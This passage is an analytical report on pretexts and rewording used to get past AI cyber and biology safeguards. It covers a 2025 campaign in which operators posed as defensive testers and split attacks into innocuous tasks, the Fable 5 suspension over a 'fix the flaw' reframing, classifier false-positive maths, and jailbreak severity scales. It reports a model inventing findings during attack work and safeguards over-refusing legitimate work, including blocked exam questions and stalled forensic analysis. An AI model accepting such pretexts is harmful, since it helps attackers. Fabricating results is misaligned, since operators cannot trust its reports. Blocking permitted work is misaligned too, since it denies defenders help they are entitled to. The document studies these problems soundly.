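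Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much larger operation. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked ordinary on its own. Anthropic doesn't identify any request that Claude refused before accepting this story.

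Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people mainly choosing targets and approving major steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The operators mostly used standard open-source tools, so they gained speed and labour far more than new techniques. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

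PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that outside critics doubted the percentage. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests in records that outsiders can't see. The claim that the group lied about its employer doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The lie worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. A test of single requests would have recorded that the lie worked and missed the later detection.

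Reports from 2026 describe wider use of AI but give less detail about pretexts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. Google later identified the first attacker using an exploit that it believes AI helped develop for a previously unknown flaw. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, reports that the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6% in Anthropic's data. The firm takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more important parts of their operations.

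### Who is missing from the records

None of these sources can give a success rate comparable with those from laboratory tests, because that would require a count of every false claim, including the ones that failed. Talos's statement that a simple claim usually worked is a judgement about the logs it found, and people who gave up after a refusal probably left fewer records. The logs also come from attackers careless enough to expose their files, who may use cruder methods than more careful attackers.

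The companies also have their own interests. Anthropic and Google choose which cases to publish, and the ones described above end with the company detecting the attacker and closing accounts. Cisco sells security products, and Talos's Nick Biasini told Axios that companies should build their own protections instead of trusting the models' protections. Still, Talos and Google independently found attackers using the competition pretext, and all three companies found false claims of legitimate security work, which makes it hard to dismiss the pattern as a product of one company's reporting.

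Well-disguised misuse may never appear in any of these reports, because the log would look like honest work. Talos often couldn't tell whether people doing security tests had a client or had invented one to persuade the model. One workspace listed the permitted targets, forbidden targets and payments for a real private bug bounty, and Talos judged its owner to be a legitimate researcher. That was probably right, but an impostor with access to similar details could write much the same file. The Portuguese-speaking tester in the table left a security report and test spreadsheets that suggested real consultancy work, but also ran password attacks on infrastructure that didn't belong to the target.

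Developers also see only the use of their own models. Mishcon de Reya warns that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers can avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other providers or open models.

### Attackers who don't need to reword anything

One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in apps that run inside Telegram, a messaging service. The model kept refusing, but this only delayed the attack, because the attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the work. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

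Other attackers may use an open model from the start and never be refused. Google's 2025 report describes malware that a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine. While running on a victim's computer, the malware prompted the open model Qwen2.5-Coder for commands to collect system information and copy documents. An IT administrator might ask for the same commands, so the request needed no cover story. The malware reached the model through an online service, probably with stolen access tokens.

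In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributes the lower cost and greater speed of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets programs use a model, and these resellers sell API access without the developer's permission.

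The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that basic security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The software gave attackers no ability they couldn't typically get elsewhere, but it searched more thoroughly and worked faster than people do. An attacker may lose very little when a leading closed model refuses to do this kind of work.

Rewording can matter more for harder tasks. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open model released in January 2026, competed well with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers who need the best model for that work still have a reason to try rewording their requests. The gap may close, since open models keep improving.

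People who use resold or stolen access to a model still face its trained refusals and any classifiers, unlike people who use an uncensored model. But a ban falls on somebody else's account, and the attacker can buy another. Cisco also found signs that some attackers were using companies' accounts without permission, according to Axios. This could weaken defences based on trusting established accounts, such as the rule that Sun and colleagues tested, because a stolen business account may have a long and innocent history and has already passed any checks on who may use the model.

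Defenders can't always switch models as easily during an emergency. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse forensic data. The refusal slowed the company's response to the attack.

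## What if the purpose cannot be read from the words?

A company investigating a break-in may need to ask a model the same questions as the people who broke in. A safeguard that checks only the exchange can't tell the investigators from the intruders. This problem was central to a June 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

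Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and that officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

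On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. When the company didn't, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

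The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given no details of the threat.

The fullest public account of Amazon's report is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

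This is a simple reframing. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the second request produced much of what the first would have.

Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

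The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

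### Defensive work or a dangerous bypass?

Moussouris doesn't accept that Amazon's researchers bypassed anything. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders routinely find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she argues that Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at repairing software. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

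Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

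A senior official also told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough.

The public evidence about what the researchers obtained favours Moussouris and Anthropic. That evidence isn't fully independent, since Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report and ran the comparisons with other models itself. Most of the experts who signed the letter hadn't read the report. But the government has published no evidence that Fable 5 gave the researchers anything they couldn't have got from another model.

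The flaws in the test were already public or deliberately planted, so the results can't show whether the technique would have led Fable 5 to find obscure flaws in harder code that other models miss. Fable 5 also answered these requests itself instead of passing them to a weaker model. The officials therefore had some reason to worry about the technique, even if its first results were ordinary.

Their reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass was much less reasonable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that probably no developer can achieve this today, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop new releases across the industry. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, which supports the first point. Anthropic accepted that governments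 should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

### When two people send the same text

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same file of code and ask it to fix the flaws and test the fixes. Of these, 990 maintain the software and ten want to break into it. If a classifier sees only the text, it can block everyone or help everyone. It could also block half of the requests at random, but that would stop about five attackers and 495 maintainers. For any particular text, on average:

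*share of attackers blocked = share of defenders blocked*

A better classifier can't escape this limit, because it can only separate inputs that differ. Having it read the reply as well doesn't help if both groups need the same reply. A script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix is supposed to prevent, so it can also serve as a proof of concept, a small program showing that someone can exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon's concern centred on Fable 5 writing proofs of concept, which security teams also use to understand and repair flaws.

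In practice, the limit applies less often than this example suggests, because many attackers reveal their purpose, as some in Cisco Talos's logs did. But prompt laundering removes these clues. If an honest person could have sent the laundered request word for word, a text-only safeguard can't block it without blocking the honest person too.

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, found that a method meant to make harmful requests resemble ordinary ones drew replies judged unsafe from eleven models in most tests. They note that a model may still be able to give a limited answer that is safe whoever is asking, which is the idea behind OpenAI's safe completions. This works better for explanations than for code, because a model can explain how a type of attack works without giving the details, but a maintainer who asks for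 a fix needs code that works.

Anthropic's new classifier has the same limit. It might catch over 99% of cases because the technique involves recognisable steps, or because it blocks most such requests, whoever sends them. The increase in blocked debugging work suggests that at least some of the improvement came from blocking honest users' requests.

### Most blocked requests can be harmless

Even when harmful and harmless requests do look different, a classifier can be very accurate and still block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

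*harmful requests blocked = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990*

*harmless requests blocked = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990*

The classifier blocks 10,980 requests, and only 9% of them are harmful. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would barely change that percentage, but reducing false positives would raise it a lot. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, which Cunningham and colleagues measured for their system that combines a probe with a classifier, there would be about 500 false positives, and two-thirds of the blocked requests would be harmful. But if only ten requests in the million were harmful, about 98% of blocks would be mistakes even at that low rate.

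False positives also fall mainly on people who work or study close to a restricted subject, which an average rate hides because most traffic is nowhere near one. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested this with 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked nine in college chemistry, eight in college medicine, and none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

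Each subject had so few questions that the individual rates are imprecise, and Anthropic has since changed the biology classifier. But the result is compatible with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, since most sessions don't involve biology. Programmers may still have had trouble despite the zero for computer security, because answering an exam question is very different from working on real code.

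Blocks can be more disruptive when a model is working through a long task. The programming tool used for this test showed them as errors, and one error can stop a whole job. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped partway through.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that false positives in cybersecurity also make everyone less safe, because defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and attackers can switch to open or foreign models while defenders wait. The Talos logs include an attacker who did switch. But a blocked programmer still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which could find all the flaws in Amazon's report. The fallback should therefore hinder defenders only slightly on simple flaws, and more on the difficult ones for which they would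 most want Fable 5.

### What users expect

Xu and colleagues also surveyed 95 people about seven requests that could come from someone with good or bad intentions. They reminded respondents that refusing could turn away honest users and that answering could help malicious ones.

| Request, with the reason given | Answer | Not sure | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers get personal data, to prevent a leak | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
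| Common scams, to check whether parents have fallen for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| How a burglar in the news did it, out of curiosity | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

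Most people didn't support answering the parent who wanted to block pornographic sites, even though the purpose was protective. That request got the least support, while nearly half would answer someone who was merely curious about a burglary. The subject seems to have mattered more than the stated purpose, although the survey didn't vary the two separately.

In a separate question, 66.3% said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The survey was small, relied on people's own judgement of their requests, and did not measure how often such refusals happen, but it suggests that they are a familiar experience.

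### Moving the boundary

Anthropic's first response to uncertainty was to widen Fable 5's safety margin. A wider margin can stop attackers even when defenders send identical text, but only by blocking the defenders too. That tradeoff is easier to justify when the possible harm is severe and few honest people need the answer.

Biology meets the first condition but not the second. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. But legitimate research can also involve dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release Fable 5 for other uses while it improved the classifier.

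In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed those blocks. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now get through much more often.

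Fable 5 still doesn't answer requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remains unsuitable for professional biology research. The identical-text limit would predict this. A better classifier can learn to allow a question about giraffes because it looks nothing like a request for help with a weapon, but a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus may have the same wording as an attacker's. If so, retraining won't help the classifier tell them apart.

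Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no before-and-after figures for attacks. The 85% figure measures the benefit to honest users, so it doesn't show whether reworded requests now get past the classifier more easily.

### Verified access

A company can get around the limit by using information that isn't in the text, such as who the user is. In the example of 1,000 identical requests, suppose 900 of the 990 maintainers have proved where they work and none of the attackers has. The service can then help those 900 and block everyone else, which stops all ten attackers and only 90 maintainers. Of the responses compared here, only verified access can help a defender while refusing an attacker who sends the same words.

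Anthropic already does this with Mythos 5 and plans something similar for high-risk security work on Fable 5. A separate programme gives life-science professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

Moussouris objects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, including many of those that most need help. Large companies can prove who they are and sign agreements, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software may find that harder. Verification also can't establish what a person will do with an answer, and attackers can steal a trusted account.

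People also disagree about who should choose the users. The US government approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, according to reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and this damaged their trust in Anthropic. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", The Jerusalem Post reports.

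### Removing the ability

A developer can also try to make a model worse at the restricted task, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. Rewording a request doesn't help if the model can't do the task.

Much of hacking is understanding how software works and where it fails, which a model can also learn from ordinary programming. Removing enough training material to eliminate the ability to hack would probably make the model much worse at writing and repairing code.

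Even a partial reduction in ability could be useful for open-weight models. Users can run such a model without any classifier or identity check, so a limit on its abilities is one of the few protections that stay with every copy. A user could try to restore the missing knowledge with further training, but that takes more skill than rewording a request. But defenders also lose the ability, and no verification programme can restore it.

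### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Some jailbreaks will always get through, so developers and governments need a way to decide which ones are urgent. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

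The level depends on scores for four things, which Anthropic calls axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

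The four scores add up to an initial level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbreak led a model to do the same thing today, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

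That is a sensible way to measure uplift, but the score depends on a comparison that people can dispute. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, other models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the capability gain would be at or near zero. Officials who believed the technique unlocked Mythos's special abilities would have scored it much higher. The scale would have made their disagreement clearer, but somebody would still have had to test whether the technique worked on harder flaws.

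*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline, focuses on who should do that testing. It recommends a permanent process run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and assess the risk. The government would then choose a response, which could range from fixing one weakness to restricting access or withdrawing a model. In June, such a process could have let the government check Anthropic's claim about weaker models for itself before acting.

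CNAS also proposed four axes, and they overlap with Anthropic's:

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work it takes to mount an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
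| Whether it lasts through long conversations and autonomous work | No separate axis | Depth |

Anthropic's draft lacks a depth axis, which is a weakness. A jailbreak that works for one reply is much less useful than one that lasts for hours of autonomous work, like the false claims of defensive testing in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Ease of weaponisation may indirectly capture some of this difference.

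Adding the scores together can also hide differences between jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale with the systems security teams use to rank software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. Anthropic's scale combines both judgements in one number, so a dangerous jailbreak that is hard to find could get the same initial level as a mild one that everybody knows. Reviewers can then raise the dangerous jailbreak's level, but they can't lower the mild one's.

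The capability axis also gives most weight to helping experts. That makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, but a jailbreak that helps only novices could still do a lot of damage if thousands of them use it.

A low score wouldn't necessarily prevent a disruptive response. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon technique involved only routine defensive work, but it still trained a classifier to block the technique and accepted more false positives as a result. The draft scale also wouldn't require a government to accept a developer's score.
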